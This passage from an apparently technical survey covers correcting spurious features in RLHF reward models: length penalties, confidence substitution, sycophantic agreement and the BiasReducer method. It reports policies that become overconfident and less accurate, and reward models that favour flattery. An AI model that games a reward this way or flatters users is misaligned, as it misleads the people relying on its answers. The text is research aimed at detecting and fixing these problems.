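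A simple case shows how this can happen without any change in how the reward model scores the second feature. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 1 point for each standard deviation of confidence. Both features are normally distributed in the policy's responses, with correlation ρ. Under ideal reinforcement learning with β = 1, the average confidence rises by

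confidence weight + ρ × length weight

and the same formula with the weights exchanged gives the change in length. The correction sets the length weight to zero. The table gives the resulting changes, in standard deviations from the original policy.

| Correlation ρ | Length, uncorrected | Length, corrected | Confidence, uncorrected | Confidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
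| −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

In the middle row, longer responses tend to be less confident, perhaps because hedges and qualifications take up words. The reward for length had been limiting the rise in confidence, so removing it doubles that rise. Removing it has no effect on confidence when the two features are uncorrelated, and reduces both when they are positively correlated.

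The reward model and the correction are identical in all three rows. Only the policy differs, so no test that scores a fixed set of responses could distinguish between them. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They construct four policies for which every measurement on a fixed test set is the same, even if the tester knows each response's true quality, yet training on the corrected scores leads to four different outcomes. They sort the possible outcomes as follows:

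| True quality after training | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also prove that we can distinguish the outcomes by measuring quality and the other features in the policies themselves, before and after the correction. The impossibility proof shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. A fixed test set can still reveal many bad corrections, such as the one for user agreement.

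### An experiment with a length penalty

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama policy using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran the training four times at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
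| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy on open questions at the original policy's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

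It is less clear that optimisation moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, which seems too little to account for a 15-point fall in accuracy. A short answer may leave out facts or reasoning that the policy needed to reach the right conclusion. The penalty also probably replaced a weak preference for length with a strong preference for brevity, because it deducted up to 8 points per 100 tokens, while Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rise only slightly with length among responses to the same prompt. Repeating the experiment with the hedging direction removed from the reward model would help test whether brevity raises confidence. If confidence still rose, brevity itself would be the likely cause, because the scores would no longer favour confident wording on average.

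Substitution requires that the two features are correlated in the policy's responses and that the scores still favour the second one. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a correlation between length and agreement in 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who described a personal conflict on Reddit. Other users had judged each of these people to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might encourage agreement. In the training experiment, however, the policy's tendency to give in to users showed no reliable change. A correlation between two features is therefore a reason to check for substitution, but it doesn't establish that substitution will occur.

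### Corrections that fail after passing a test

An earlier length correction by Huang and colleagues shows how relying on a fixed test can cause problems in practice. It estimates how scores depend on length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. This nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length on general instructions but made matters worse on the mathematics problems. There, the four newer reward models came to favour longer responses to the same problem, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.15, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

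According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues warned in 2025 that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and perform poorly in later use. Such failures are to be expected when one correction applies to every prompt. If length is mostly padding in arithmetic answers but mostly useful detail in travel advice, a length penalty that suits the first will be wrong for the second.

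Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preferences of this kind, including Bu and colleagues' paper. Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the policies that used them, but the papers didn't report enough about other features to rule out substitution. The papers on the remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of a policy's responses. The published results are too incomplete to tell whether these last 25 methods failed.

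The researchers recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two different policies, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement as well as quality. To distinguish two kinds of overcorrection, they suggest removing different fractions of the feature and measuring quality each time. If some partial removal improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature carried information that the reward model needed. By this reasoning, full removal of the confidence-label directions was too strong for AllenAI-Llama-8B, since removing half of them improved its calibration.

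### Choosing a correction for each dataset

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring weights w and leaves the internal state alone. For a single direction, this is equivalent to removing it from the internal state. In the two-number example, removing (1, 0) from the weights (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), and the response (3, 4) again scores 3.2. *BiasReducer* differs in how it finds the directions and decides which to remove.

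BiasReducer first trains a sparse autoencoder on differences between the internal states of chosen and rejected responses. Unlike Movva and colleagues' autoencoder, this one reserves a slot for each of several features named in advance, such as length, confidence and agreement. BiasReducer trains each slot on both controlled rewrites and natural differences between responses. A separate term absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, so that traces of rewriting don't count as length or confidence. For each feature, BiasReducer then finds the direction in which the internal state varies with that slot. It uses the removal strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set amount.

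Given a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how closely the scores vary with them and by how much removing each one would change the scores. It doesn't require data on which responses people preferred. It then removes the highest-ranked feature, or several at once.

The researchers compared two methods: the version that removes several features, and further training on mismatched pairs, which borrow responses from other prompts as in *RRM*. The table gives the average accuracy gain, in points, across five reward models.

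| Test | Training on mismatched pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard part of RM-Bench | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the user's choice | 4.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 4.6 | 6.9 |

BiasReducer helped every reward model on every test, although even the 18-point gain on the Arena pairs only raised average accuracy from about 33% to 51%. These tests favour any method that weakens a feature, because they concentrate on cases where the feature points to the worse response. In ordinary comparisons, a longer or better formatted response is often the better one, so weakening these features can lower accuracy. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but only for data that resembles the comparisons used to set it.

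The results with policies are more reassuring. The researchers used one corrected reward model, built on Mistral-7B, for both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning with two policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses to be less needlessly wordy and less sycophantic than those produced with the original scores, and similar in quality. This covers most of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, but the judge did not rate confidence, which changed in their length experiment. The fall in sycophancy is consistent with the poor results for user agreement, since a judge may notice less flattery even if the reward model still prefers a user's wrong arithmetic answer.

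All of these methods need examples that separate the feature from everything else. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were nearly always digressions, so a direction found by comparing them with other responses would combine sustainability with digression. Removing that direction could make the reward model penalise digressions of every kind less.

Even if removing one learned pattern left the others unchanged, it would correct only part of the error. Suppose the reward model had split its penalty evenly, with −0.35 for mentioning sustainability and −0.35 for digressing. When a user asks about carbon footprints, a relevant answer loses 0.35 for mentioning sustainability and an answer that avoids the subject loses 0.35 for digressing, so each has a 50% chance of winning. Removing the sustainability penalty raises the relevant answer's chance to 59%. But an answer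 about formal wear that digresses into recycling would now beat an on-topic answer 41% of the time, when annotators chose it only 33% of the time, because the removal doesn't increase the penalty for digressing to compensate. To increase it, the developer would have to train the model on comparisons in which people reject digressions on many subjects.
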